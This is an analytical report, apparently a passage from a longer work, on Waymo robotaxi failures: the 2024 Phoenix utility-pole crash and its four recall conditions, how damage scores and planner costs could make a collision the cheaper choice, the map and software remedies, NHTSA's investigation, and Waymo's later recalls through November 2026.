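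A company can also protect its whole fleet before it has a fix by keeping its cars out of situations they handle badly. Waymo did this in November 2026, when it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after repeated errors in construction zones and after California regulators intervened (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Tow trucks are harder to avoid than freeways because they can appear on any street, but the cars could have kept a greater distance from every towed vehicle until the new software was ready.

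## A car drives into a utility pole, May 2024

At 11:47 on the morning of 21 May 2024, an empty driverless Waymo car was heading north along an alley in central Phoenix, near Seventh Avenue and Roosevelt Street, to pick up a passenger. The weather was clear. As the car began to pull over, its front hit a wooden utility pole on the right side of the alley at 8 mph. The passenger, a visitor who wanted to try the service, heard the crash while she waited. "It never made it to pick us up," she said in 12News' *Waymo vehicle involved in Phoenix crash*.

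*Report 30270-7794* (2024), Waymo's SGO report on the crash, gives the time, speed and direction. Waymo filed it within the five-day deadline because the crash led to a tow, which only the Waymo car can have needed this time. The report uses Arizona's time zone, so the doubts about the December times don't apply. *Waymo vehicle crashes 1 week after federal investigation launched into accidents* (Hahne, 2024) cites the Phoenix police as placing the crash on Tuesday afternoon. Waymo's time is probably better because it is exact to the minute.

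Accounts of the damage also differ. The police called it minor and Waymo reported "some damage", but ABC 17 News' *Waymo recalls driverless cars* describes the car as "severely damaged" and cites Waymo's filings. Waymo's recall report doesn't support such strong wording. As in December, the tow doesn't show how severe the damage was. The pole had a small dent and stayed in service, according to Koopman's blog post *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024).

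*Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole* (Wessling, 2024) describes an alley with wooden poles along both sides, level with the road surface and with no kerb in front of them. Yellow lines along both sides marked the path for vehicles. Koopman added that garage entrances took up most of the alley's edges, so a car could drive on the whole surface except where a pole stood. Waymo marked the car as within its operational design domain.

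In December the pickup had been moving in the same direction as the Waymo cars, which made both impacts weaker. The pole was fixed, so the car hit it at the full 8 mph, about the speed a car would reach if dropped from 65 centimetres.

The car had plenty of room to stop. Gentle braking of 2 metres per second squared brings a car from 8 mph to a halt in a little over 3 metres, and Waymo's lidar can detect objects much farther away than that. The pole was also stationary, so the prediction error that Waymo blamed for the December collisions can't explain this one.

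### The four conditions

Waymo wrote in its recall report that a car could hit a "pole or pole-like permanent object" when four conditions were all present, each of which removed something that would normally have prevented the collision.

One condition was that the object had to be within the boundaries of the road, with no hard road edge in the map between it and the drivable surface. On most streets, utility poles stand behind a kerb that is in the map, so a planner that keeps the car on the road also keeps it away from the poles, however the perception software has assessed them. The alley had no kerb to map. A human driver could have seen from the yellow lines where not to go, but Waymo did not mention the lines in the recall report. Its planner may well have treated them as crossable, since pulling over on an ordinary street often means crossing a painted line.

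Another condition was that the perception software had assigned the object a low damage score. Waymo did not define this score or say what counts as low. Presumably it expresses how much harm contact with the object would do. The score shows that the car had detected the pole, because the software must detect an object before scoring it. Koopman also wrote that the software had correctly classified the object as a utility pole. That is plausible, but Waymo did not report which type the software had assigned.

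The object also had to lie in the car's intended path, and Waymo gave the example of pulling over near the object. The car could therefore have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. Suppose the alley was 6 metres wide and the pole 30 centimetres thick, with its centre half a metre from the right-hand edge. A Jaguar I-Pace, about 1.9 metres wide, would pass the pole with 1.4 metres to spare if it kept to the middle. If it pulled over until its right side was 30 centimetres from the edge, the pole would be directly in front of its right front corner. With these example dimensions, a car could drive the whole alley many times and never plan a path through a pole. Koopman was willing to bet that the car would have managed normal driving there. If he is right, a road test that consisted of driving through the alley would have missed the problem.

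The last condition was that no other object near the pole would have made the car react. If a rubbish bin or a parked car had been beside the pole, the planner could have steered the car around both, even though the pole's score was still wrong.

Waymo wrote that a collision "could occur" when all four conditions were true. The natural reading is that each condition was needed, though Waymo did not say that a collision was impossible otherwise. The reasons above support this reading, since any one of a mapped edge, a high score, a path down the middle or a bin in the right place would probably have prevented the crash.

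The defect needed four conditions to cause a crash, but the layout of a place can satisfy several of them at once. If the conditions were independent and each held at one pole in ten, all four would hold at one pole in 10,000. In an alley lined with poles and without kerbs, however, the map condition may hold at every pole, and often nothing else stands close by, which satisfies a second condition. If the other two each still held at one pole in ten, all four would hold at one pole in 100. Picking up a passenger in such an alley also requires the car to pull over, which satisfies a third. The combination was therefore probably much more common in alleys than a count over all of Phoenix's streets would suggest.

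### Why a driving system grades objects

Unlike Waymo's software, which scored the utility pole for damage, some planners more or less try to avoid everything solid. The one in *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) adds an overlap cost of 1 whenever a path runs into the predicted position of any obstacle, soft or hard. It adds a further cost for passing too close, which grows with the car's speed.

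But roads are full of things a car should not brake hard for. Waymo (2020) gave a plastic bag, a scrap of tyre, a cardboard box and a lost pair of pants as examples of road debris. Suppose a car doing 45 mph (20 metres per second) brakes at 8 metres per second squared for a plastic bag, and a human driver one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard. The car in front slows by 12 metres per second before the driver behind starts braking. That difference in speed remains while both cars brake, so the second car hits the first at a closing speed of 12 metres per second, or 27 mph. Swerving avoids this crash but can cause another in the next lane.

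Driving over objects is also risky. In one crash report that NHTSA published, Waymo said that debris lodged in a wheel well of one of its cars and caught fire as the car drove on. In February 2023, a driverless Waymo car in San Francisco hit cardboard debris at 12 mph. Waymo recorded damage to the car in *Report 30270-5081* (2023) but didn't specify whether the cardboard was a flattened sheet or a box with something heavy inside. A system deciding whether to brake must resolve the same uncertainty, usually within a few seconds.

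So it is hard to do without some way of grading objects. A system that grades them can brake for a brick and continue over a leaf, but a grade that is too low removes the main reason for avoiding the object.

### Waymo's patent application on drivable objects

Waymo was working on this problem more than seven years before the crash in the alley. In *Determining Drivability of Objects for Autonomous Vehicles*, a patent application Waymo filed in October 2016, Ferguson, Wendel and colleagues (2018) wrote that autonomous cars often stopped abruptly or swerved for objects they could have driven over. They proposed a classifier, software that sorts objects into categories, to decide which objects a car can drive over without damaging itself.

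Suppose a car using this method approaches a cyclist in the street, a pedestrian on the pavement, and a plastic bag and a brick in the lane. The perception system lists all four, with characteristics such as location, size, shape, speed, density and texture. Before judging whether the car can drive over anything, the software removes vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians from the list. The car should never drive over any of these, so removing them saves computing power and avoids classification errors. The software can also leave out objects that are already on the map or far from the car's path.

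Only the bag and the brick remain, and the classifier places each in one of four categories:

- Drivable, such as paper or leaves.
- Drivable if the car straddles it, such as a low piece of scrap metal that fits between the wheels.
- Not drivable, such as a brick.
- Not drivable but likely to move away, such as a squirrel.

Each answer comes with a confidence value. In the application's example, the software treats an object as drivable only if its confidence in that answer exceeds 0.9, while a confidence of 0.25 is enough for "not drivable". The thresholds differ because an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than driving over a brick. If the software classifies the bag as drivable, the car drives over it, perhaps after slowing down a little. For the brick, the car stops or goes around. Ferguson and colleagues also described a version without fixed thresholds, in which the confidence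 value determines how sharply the car slows.

The classifier learns from examples, and the application describes an inexpensive way to label them. The software can label an object "drivable" if a vehicle drove over it and "not drivable" if the vehicle slowed down or went around it. This should produce many useful labels for bags and tyre scraps, but probably far fewer for utility poles, because drivers seldom come close enough to a pole for their behaviour to show whether it is drivable.

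The method as described would still have dealt with the Phoenix pole, because it includes a height rule. The car should never drive over an object about as tall as its bumper or taller, so the software does not need a classifier to decide, and a utility pole is easily tall enough. But the height rule is optional in the patent claims. The broadest claim only requires the software to remove vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians before classification. A system built to that claim alone would send a pole to the classifier along with the bags and bricks, and the car's response would depend on what the classifier had learned.

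The application does not show what software Waymo's cars ran in 2024. Companies patent many methods they never use, and the software may have changed a lot in seven years. Waymo did keep pursuing the patent, and it obtained the European version in May 2023, a year before the crash, according to the European Patent Office's *Determining Drivability of Objects for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). The application's definition of "drivable" also refers to damage, so the damage score could plausibly have developed from the method in the application. But the height rule suggests that the two differed a lot, at least in how they treated poles.

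Waymo does not appear to have published a patent or paper that defines a damage score for fixed objects, but some of its later patents cover related subjects. Waymo filed one on "collision costs" in December 2022 and obtained it in June 2026, according to *Waymo LLC*, IPqwery's listing of the company's patents. It covers road users in the next lane. The software works out the smallest movement by such a road user that would probably cause a collision, and compares it with how often people have made movements of that size. This method does not apply to poles, because they don't move. In another patent, listed in Justia's *Patents Assigned to Waymo LLC*, a neural network estimates how uncomfortable the car's driving makes other people on the road.

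*Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds* (2025), a paper on off-road driving by researchers outside Waymo, gives an exact definition of a stand-in for the probability of damage, based on how much a tyre deforms. It measures the distance from a point on the squashed tyre to the centre of the wheel and scales it from 0, for a tyre pressed flat against the rim, to 1, for an undeformed tyre. This measure suits rocks and ruts but would be little use for a pole, which a car hits with its bumper rather than its wheels. According to the paper, earlier off-road research had mostly overlooked vehicle damage or relied on simple hand-made rules.

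### How a low score can make a collision the cheaper choice

Many planners choose between paths by adding up penalties for each one. In *RACP*, Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024) described a planner that generates many candidate paths, discards any that break fixed constraints, and picks the one with the lowest total penalty. They treat the risk of a collision as its probability multiplied by its severity. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) presents a more detailed calculation that allows for uncertainty about another vehicle's position, heading and speed, and is fast enough to run while a car is driving.

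Risk is much simpler to calculate for a pole in the middle of the planned path. The pole's position is known and it doesn't move, so the probability of contact is close to 1 and the risk depends almost entirely on how severe the collision would be. If the software badly underestimates the severity, it will also badly underestimate the risk.

Waymo has not published the penalties its planner uses, so the numbers in this example are invented. A car can pull over to the edge of the alley along a path that passes through the pole, or it can stop further out. Stopping further out carries a penalty of 2 units, because the car blocks more of the alley and the passenger has further to walk. For any contact, the penalty for expected damage is 100 units multiplied by the object's damage score. The planner selects the path with the lower total penalty.

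| Situation | Path through the pole | Stopping further out | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pole has a score of 0.9 | 90 | 2 | Stop further out |
| The pole has a score of 0.01 | 1 | 2 | Drive into the pole |
| The pole has a score of 0.01, and a bin beside it has a score of 0.9 | 91 | 2 | Stop further out |
| The pole has a score of 0.01, and the map has a hard road edge in front of it | Not allowed | 2 | Stop further out |

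The planner's choice changes at a score of 0.02, where both paths have a penalty of 2 units. Below that score, it selects the path with the collision for a small gain in convenience. Its arithmetic is correct in every row, and the crash in the second row results only from the wrong score.

The other rows correspond to Waymo's remaining conditions. The bin adds a penalty to the path without changing the pole's own score. In this example, the hard road edge rules out the path, however low its score. This is an assumption about how Waymo's planner treats such edges, but the word "hard" and the inclusion of the missing edge among the conditions suggest it. A car driving down the middle of the alley would not need to consider the path through the pole.

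Waymo could make the car somewhat safer by raising the penalty for all damage, but the planner still couldn't distinguish a pole from a plastic bag with the same score. If the multiplier were 1,000 instead of 100, the path through the pole would carry a penalty of 10 units even at a score of 0.01, and the car would stop further out. But a plastic bag correctly scored at 0.01 would then carry the same penalty, and the planner would allow up to 10 units' worth of braking or swerving to miss it, which the grading was meant to prevent.

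### Where the low score may have come from

Koopman's explanation, which he labelled as speculation, was that the software may have a setting for whether each type of object is acceptable to hit. He thought people probably fill in these settings at least partly by hand, and that the one for utility poles was wrong. Every utility pole that a Waymo car passed would then have had the same low score. Kerbs and ordinary driving paths would have kept cars away from the poles, so the mistake would have gone unnoticed until a car pulled over in an alley.

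This would fit Waymo's description, which covers poles and pole-like objects in general. But Waymo listed the low score as a condition of the defect, which would be odd wording if every pole had one. Its spokesperson also told TechCrunch that the cars had trouble with narrow, permanent objects on the road "in certain situations". Neither point is strong evidence against Koopman, because the other three conditions would limit the situations anyway.

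The perception system may instead have calculated the score with a learned model. The model could then have given sensible scores to some poles but not to others, perhaps those of an unusual thickness or in an unusual place. A model trained mainly on debris would have had few training examples of tall, thin objects standing in the road, so its scores for them could be unpredictable.

The score may also have been accurate but measured the wrong thing. An impact at 8 mph has a twenty-fifth of the energy of one at 40 mph, so a score that took speed into account could be low for any slow pullover. This seems less likely, because the planner decides the car's future speed, and Waymo wrote that perception assigned the score to the object. It is also unclear whose damage the score measured. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) calculates the risk of a collision from the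 automated car's point of view, and the risk to whatever the car hits can be quite different. A small dent is little damage to a utility pole, so a score for harm to the pole would have been correctly low.

Each explanation would require a different fix. If someone had entered a wrong setting, one correction would change how the cars handle utility poles in every city, though Waymo would still have to check the settings for other objects. An error in a learned model would be harder to fix, because engineers can't look up the model's mistakes in a list, and it might make the same mistake with a bollard or a signpost.

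## New software, a new map and the second recall, May to June 2024

Waymo dated its first map changes to 21 May 2024, the day of the pole crash. On 22 May, its Field Safety Committee took over the analysis of the crash and the work on a software fix and a map fix. Waymo installed the new software on all its driverless cars between 29 May and 3 June. By 6 June, every car was also using a map from 4 June or later. Waymo gave these dates in recall report 24E-049, which it filed on 10 June.

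*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company organises this work. A risk management programme handles possible safety problems before new software goes on the road. A field safety programme handles problems that emerge afterwards, including concerns raised by employees, riders, suppliers and the public. The Safety Board, made up of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, sits above both. On 5 June, the board decided that the old combination of software and map warranted a recall report. By then every car had the new software, but some may not yet have had the new map.

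The report covered 672 driving systems, up from 444 in February. Waymo counted only vehicles capable of driving without a human, though ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates* called this the entire fleet. Waymo also wrote the account of the crash that ABC News attributed to NHTSA.

### Faster than in February

The table counts days from each crash.

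| Step | Towed pickup | Utility pole |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo starts installing new software | 9 | 8 |
| All cars have the new software | 32 | 13 |
| All cars have the new map | No map change | 16 |
| The Safety Board decides to file | 58 | 15 |
| Waymo files the recall report | 64 | 20 |

Waymo produced the second software fix hardly any faster than the first. It saved the most time in deciding to file the recall, and it also installed the fix in 5 days instead of 23. The earlier installation ran over Christmas and New Year, which may partly explain why it took longer.

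The fleet had also grown by half, which offset part of the gain. If Waymo updated its cars at a steady pace both times, the old software stayed in use for about 9,100 car-days after the pickup collisions and about 7,100 after the pole crash.

The quicker decision probably had several causes. NHTSA had opened a wider investigation of Waymo's cars eight days before the pole crash. Waymo had already recalled its software over two light contacts with a pickup, so it would have been hard to argue that driving into a pole didn't warrant a recall. In the February report, Waymo had stressed that the situation was exceptionally rare and listed five discussions with NHTSA. The June report did neither, though Waymo may have talked to the agency without mentioning it.

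NHTSA acknowledged Waymo's recall report two days after the company filed it and, unlike in February, did not ask for an amended one. According to TechCrunch, Waymo told The Verge, a technology news site, about the recall while NHTSA was still preparing the documents for publication.

### What each remedy changes

The map update deals with the missing hard road edge by adding one between poles and the drivable surface.

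The software update probably deals with the low score, but Waymo described it only as an improvement in the system's "response" to poles and pole-like permanent objects. Waymo may have raised the scores, or it may have left them alone and made the planner avoid anything shaped like a pole. ABC 17 News reported that the new software makes the cars more likely to avoid things that appear to be poles, which is consistent with either change.

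Neither remedy removes the other two conditions. Waymo's cars still have to pull over near poles, and whether a bin or a parked car stands beside one still depends on chance.

The new edges may have a small drawback. In the example alley from the previous section, the inner face of the pole is 65 centimetres from the side of the alley. If Waymo drew the edge as a continuous line along the poles, a car that could once have stopped close to the side between two poles now has to stop 65 centimetres further out and block more of the alley. Waymo could avoid this by drawing a short edge around each pole, but it has not published how it drew the edges.

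The map and the software together protect better than either alone because a crash then requires both to fail at the same pole. In an invented example, 10,000 poles stand in roadways without kerbs across Waymo's service areas. The map lacks an edge at 1 in 200 of them, and the software fails to respond properly to 1 in 1,000.

- With only the map, 50 poles are unprotected.
- With only the software, 10 are.
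- With both, and if their failures are independent, the expected number is 0.05, or about a 1 in 20 chance that even one pole is unprotected.

Independence is an optimistic assumption. Waymo's mapping team works from sensor recordings, so a thin pole half hidden by a bush might be missed by both the team and the software on the car. If the software fails at one in ten of the poles that the mapping team missed, five poles are unprotected. That is a hundred times as many as under independence, but half as many as with the software alone.

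There is some reason to expect map failures and perception failures to be at least partly independent. A map goes out of date when the street changes, whereas the perception software works from what the sensors detect at that moment. That software can misjudge a pole that the mapping team, with more time, would easily recognise.

### What remains exposed

If a utility company puts up a pole after Waymo has mapped an alley, or the mapping team overlooks one, the map has no edge there and the car depends entirely on the software. NHTSA raised a similar concern when it asked Waymo how it handles signs and other traffic control devices that are moved after the initial mapping.

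The software update may not help if the software gives too low a score to a new kind of permanent object that is not much like a pole, such as a low concrete block. A hard road edge on the map would help, but only if the mapping team had drawn one. Waymo mentioned only poles and similar objects when it described its map update.

The map does not protect the car from hitting temporary objects. Ferguson and colleagues noted in their patent on drivable objects that stored map information would not include road debris. For such objects, the car can rely only on its own assessment, as it did with the pole.

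One later crash may belong in this group. At 4:25 one morning in November 2024, a driverless Waymo car travelling at 43 mph in Chandler, near Phoenix, drove into a broken street sign that lay across its lane, according to a crash report that NHTSA published. Street signs are pole-like permanent objects, usually behind a kerb, but this one had fallen and become debris. Waymo did not state the cause, and the car may have detected the sign too late to stop.

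Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) shows that collisions with chains and gates also continued, happening as late as December 2024, six months after the pole remedy.

### Was the map wrong?

Koopman argued that the map had no error, since it correctly marked the alley as drivable, and that changing it was only a workaround. He blamed a wrong setting, which he suspected applied to utility poles everywhere. If he was right, the new map edges would keep cars away from poles without correcting that setting.

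Waymo's wording suggests that the map was also at fault. It wrote that the update would "ensure that the map meets Waymo specifications" near poles by including a hard road edge, so the specifications probably already required an edge and the map lacked one. Waymo also recalled the map along with the software, which supports this reading.

Waymo did not say when it wrote the specifications. If it wrote the rule about poles after the crash, the old map may have met every rule that applied when the mapping team made it.

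The disagreement is partly about what counts as an error. A map can describe a surface accurately and still violate a specification that requires an edge in front of each pole. Koopman himself attributed the crash partly to the map, writing that it had led the car to treat the pole's location as a safe place to pull over.

Koopman has the better argument about which fault matters more. Going by Waymo's four conditions, either remedy would probably have prevented this crash. But a correct response to poles also protects the car where they are unmapped, while adding an edge to the map helps only at that location. Waymo evidently did not consider the map change sufficient either, because it also changed the software.

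His account of what went wrong inside the software is much less certain, and he offered it as speculation. The table compares the dispute's main claims with Waymo's recall report.

| Claim | Support in the recall report |
|---|---|
| The software detected the pole | Strongly implied, since perception scores objects it has detected |
| The pole had a low damage score | Strongly implied, since Waymo lists a low score among the conditions |
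| The software correctly classified it as a utility pole | None |
| Every utility pole had a low score | None |
| The map lacked an edge that the specifications required | Implied, but the date of the specifications is unknown |

The extent of the fault depends on how the software classified the pole. If it had misclassified the pole as a tall weed, a low score would have been correct for a weed, and poles it classified correctly would not have been at risk. Koopman's conclusion about all utility poles depends on the software having classified this one correctly.

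Ferguson and colleagues described a design in which neither account is quite right. The software first identifies the type of object detected, then passes that type to the drivability classifier along with the object's size, shape and other characteristics. In such a system, a correctly recognised pole could still get a low score if another of its characteristics was unusual, while the pole next to it could get a high one. No public information shows whether Waymo's cars used this design in 2024.

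### How a low score could pass Waymo's tests

Koopman also asked how a low score for utility poles could have got through peer review, simulation and road testing. He was shocked that it took a crash to find it. Waymo does not appear to have answered him publicly, but a plausible explanation is that the other three conditions usually hid the error.

According to Webb and colleagues, Waymo evaluates its driving software's behaviour on three main capabilities: avoiding crashes, completing trips without a human driver and following the rules of the road. A car that gives a pole behind a kerb the wrong score and drives past it still does well on all three, because it would behave the same way whether the score was 0.9 or 0.01.

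Driving more miles does little to reveal an error like this. A safe pass is evidence that the score is correct only if a wrong score would have made a safe pass less likely. When the map shows a kerb between the car and the pole, the car will almost certainly pass safely whether or not the score is correct, so even a million such passes would give engineers almost no evidence about the score.

Simulation can have the same blind spot. Webb and colleagues explained that, besides replaying recorded drives, Waymo simulates what the car would have done if a human test driver had not taken over. Either method could have exposed the low score only if the drive included a pullover beside a pole with no mapped edge and nothing else nearby. Waymo also tests scenarios it has reason to expect in a particular operational design domain, but this covers only the scenarios someone has thought of.

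Peer review is different because reviewers can look at the software itself. If Waymo kept a list of object types with a setting for each, a reviewer could have spotted the wrong entry for utility poles, whereas a learned model has no such entry to check. Koopman's question is hardest to answer if his explanation is right, which is a modest reason to suspect a learned model instead.

Engineers can look for hidden errors by switching off one protection at a time. In simulation, they could delete the hard road edges from the map of an ordinary street and have the car pull over beside utility poles. If the software scored the poles sensibly, the car would still avoid them. It is not publicly known whether Waymo ran tests like this before the crash.

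This explanation has a problem if every pole had a low score. NHTSA's questions to Waymo refer to mapping private properties as well as roads, and in places like car parks, posts and pillars often stand on open ground. The error should have shown up there fairly often, but Waymo's recall report describes only one pole crash. Perhaps the mapping team nearly always drew edges around such objects, or perhaps only some poles had low scores. The second possibility would be evidence against Koopman's view that the error applied everywhere.

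Waymo's own data could probably settle the matter. The most useful data would be the scores that the old software gave to utility poles across the fleet. If poles behind kerbs also had low scores, the error was widespread but had gone unnoticed because of the kerbs. If nearly all of those poles had high scores, the error was rare, which would be enough to explain why the tests missed it.

Waymo could also run the old software in a simulation of the alley, then repeat the run separately with a hard road edge, a bin beside the pole, and the car driving down the middle. If the car hit the pole only in the original run, that would confirm each of the other conditions could hide a low score. Test records from before May 2024 would show whether anyone had tried a pullover beside a pole without a kerb.

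NHTSA asked for much of this on 11 June, the day after Waymo filed the recall report. Its request covered collisions with stationary objects in general. The agency asked for all related tests and simulations, every relevant design change since March 2020 with the reason for it, and Waymo's assessment of the failure mechanisms. It also asked whether the car had detected a potential or actual collision in each incident. If the software predicted contact with the pole and the car drove on anyway, that would be strong evidence that the low score caused the collision.

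Waymo's answers to that request do not appear to be public. In the public copy of its reply to a separate NHTSA investigation in 2026, Waymo's answer on how it maps school zones is blank.

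## The federal investigation and later recalls, May 2024 to November 2026

NHTSA had been investigating Waymo for eight days when the car hit the pole in the alley. The investigation, PE24016, ran for 14 months. It probably provides the best public evidence on whether Waymo's cars kept making mistakes like the two in Phoenix, because NHTSA could demand data that the company does not publish.

NHTSA opened the investigation on 13 May 2024. Its opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2024), lists 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes and none with injuries. In the crashes, Waymo's cars hit objects such as gates, chains and parked vehicles. The other five incidents, taken from public sources, included cars driving in the opposing lane near oncoming traffic and cars entering construction zones.

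The two collisions with the towed pickup were not among the 22, and neither of their crash report numbers appears in NHTSA's list. This is presumably because the investigation focused on crashes in which nobody was driving another vehicle, and Waymo had already filed a recall over the pickup. The list does include the February 2023 collision with cardboard debris in San Francisco.

On 23 May, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) added nine incidents, for a total of 31. One was the pole crash, which had happened two days earlier. NHTSA did not yet have a crash report number for it and cited a YouTube video instead. The agency was concerned that several of the 31 incidents involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

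### A tree on tow

Another of the nine added incidents resembles the December collisions. On 13 May 2024, the day the investigation opened, a Waymo car in Phoenix repeatedly left its lane while following a towed tree. NHTSA's source was an Instagram video, and the agency's one-line description mentions no collision. By then, all of Waymo's driverless cars had been running the fix for towed vehicles for four months.

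In its next letter, on 11 June, NHTSA asked how Waymo's system accounts for normally stationary objects that it detects as moving, such as objects towed in a trailer. The agency probably had the tree incident in mind, though its question did not mention the tree.

The question suggests a possible explanation: because trees almost never move, software that relies heavily on an object's type might predict that a tree will stay where it is. If the car and the trailer were 20 metres apart and both travelling at 10 metres per second, the software would then predict a collision in two seconds, although the gap wasn't closing. The planner would look for a way around the tree. A moment later the tree would have moved on and the lane ahead would look clear, so the car would return to it until the software made the same prediction again. This would produce repeated lane departures, but a planner designed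 to leave more room around overhanging branches could produce them too.

Waymo's software apparently predicted the wrong motion for the towed pickup, whereas the difficulty with a tree on a trailer would be that it moves at all. In both cases, the motion the sensors measure conflicts with how that type of object usually behaves, and a forecast that just extended the measured motion would have been about right.

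This incident suggests that the first recall's remedy was narrow, or at least that it did not enable the cars to handle every towed object, but it does not show that the remedy failed. Waymo had defined that defect by a towed vehicle that persistently stayed out of line with the vehicle towing it, and NHTSA did not describe the tree as misaligned in this way. The remedy might even have contributed to the incident. If Waymo had made the planner leave more room around towed objects, the car could have left its lane to avoid a wide tree.

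For every incident on the list, NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the system's decisions and to supply video alongside the car's planned path and its predictions of how other road users would move. For the incident involving the tree, this material would show directly whether the software predicted that the tree would stay still. Waymo's reply does not appear to be public.

### Gates and chains

In May 2025, a year into the investigation, Waymo filed its third recall, which covered 1,212 systems and concerned collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had cited seven of these collisions, from December 2022 to April 2024. Waymo told the agency about nine more, from 28 February to 11 December 2024. None of the 16 collisions injured anyone.

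Waymo wrote that it had already identified the problem and was working on software updates when NHTSA began its investigation. The last of these updates reached the whole fleet between 7 November and 26 December 2024. The Safety Board decided to file a recall on 1 May 2025, 126 days after the last car received the update. The same step had taken 26 days in the first recall and two days in the second.

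Gates and chains, like the pole, are fixed objects that can stand in a car's path with no kerb in front of them. Waymo attributed these collisions either to how the system detected the object or to how it responded. A chain is much harder to detect than a pole. A chain 3 centimetres thick looks as thin from 3 metres away as a pole 30 centimetres thick does from 30 metres, and a car travelling at 8 mph needs about 3 metres to stop gently.

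The collision on 11 December came after the remedy for poles, but that remedy covered only poles and pole-like objects, so it did not fail here. The collision does show that whatever Waymo changed about how the cars respond to poles did not reliably carry over to other fixed objects.

It is harder to tell whether the update for gates and chains worked. The collision on 11 December happened while Waymo was still installing it, and the company did not specify which version the car was running. Waymo wrote only that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions.

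Waymo listed no collisions in the nearly 20 weeks between the end of the installation and the recall filing. There had been nine in the 41 weeks from 28 February to 11 December, and at that pace there would have been about four more. By a rough Poisson estimate, the chance of having none if the new software were no better is between 1% and 2%. However, the recall concerned the old software, so Waymo may have had no reason to list a collision involving the new version.

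Waymo and NHTSA may also have disagreed about how to judge these crashes. Waymo wrote that it had discussed "comparative risk" with the agency, which presumably means comparing its cars with human drivers. By that standard, an occasional slow collision with a chain could be acceptable if the cars crash less often overall than human drivers. NHTSA's remark about a competent driver implies a different standard, under which hitting a visible gate is a problem even if the cars' overall safety record is good.

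### How the investigation ended

NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 July 2025 without further action. By then it had counted 367 incidents, 109 of them crashes, including one that caused an injury, according to the article *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

In its June 2024 letter, NHTSA had asked Waymo for every similar incident it knew of since July 2021, and had defined "similar" broadly enough to include any likely traffic violation. The rise from 31 to 367 therefore does not mean that the cars had become ten times worse. Crashes made up 77% of the original 22 incidents and 30% of the final 367, as would be expected if the first list came mostly from mandatory crash reports and the later one added many incidents without a crash.

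NHTSA said it closed the case based on its analysis of the available data and two recalls, one for poles and one for gates and chains (Shepardson, 2025, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*).

Both of those recalls were about hitting objects, whereas NHTSA's investigation also covered construction zones, traffic signals and signs, and traffic laws. NHTSA did not pursue these other issues further, perhaps for good reasons in Waymo's data. But two of the 31 incidents from 2024 involved road works or a coned-off detour near a freeway ramp, and Waymo later recalled its software twice over closed freeway lanes.

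### Eight recalls by November 2026

Waymo's filings show eight recalls of its driving software by the end of November 2026.

| Filed | Failure | Systems | Events behind the recall | Remedy at the time of filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Towed vehicle out of line | 444 | 2 collisions | On all cars |
| June 2024 | Poles | 672 | 1 collision | On all cars |
| May 2025 | Gates and chains | 1,212 | 16 collisions | On all cars |
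| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations | On all cars |
| May 2026 | Flooded roads | 3,791 | 1 car drove on into a flooded section | Temporary limits on driving |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 entries | Installation under way |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 entries | Temporary halt to freeway driving |
| November 2026 | Officers directing traffic | 4,488 | 1 collision | On all cars |

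Errors in press reports make it harder to count the recalls and the vehicles they covered. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) covered the freeway construction recall but linked to filing 26E-026, which is about floods, so a reader could easily mistake the two recalls for one. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that one report gave 3,871 vehicles for the November recalls, which is the number from June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives 4,488 for each November recall.

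The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As with the pole, the car detected the hazard but did not respond to it properly. That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places on faster roads where they might meet floods. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report, and NHTSA required an amended report describing one.

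The recall over officers directing traffic followed a collision in which a Waymo car had been obeying an officer until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for hand signals. The car presumably treated the instruction as over once it could no longer see the officer. Waymo finished installing an update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

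The recalls over flooded roads and police hand signals were Waymo's first on those subjects, so neither is evidence that an earlier fix had failed. Hand signals were already a concern for NHTSA, whose June 2024 letter included failures to follow instructions from people authorised to direct traffic.

### School buses

Waymo introduced the school-bus defect in a software update released on 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. The software already had features to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, it wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they moved off while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September.

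NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after an incident in Atlanta. According to NHTSA, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and past its extended stop arm while students were getting off. Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way.

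The incidents continued after Waymo finished installing the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, is looking into several in Austin, Texas. It lists two that happened about eight weeks later, on 12 and 14 January 2026.

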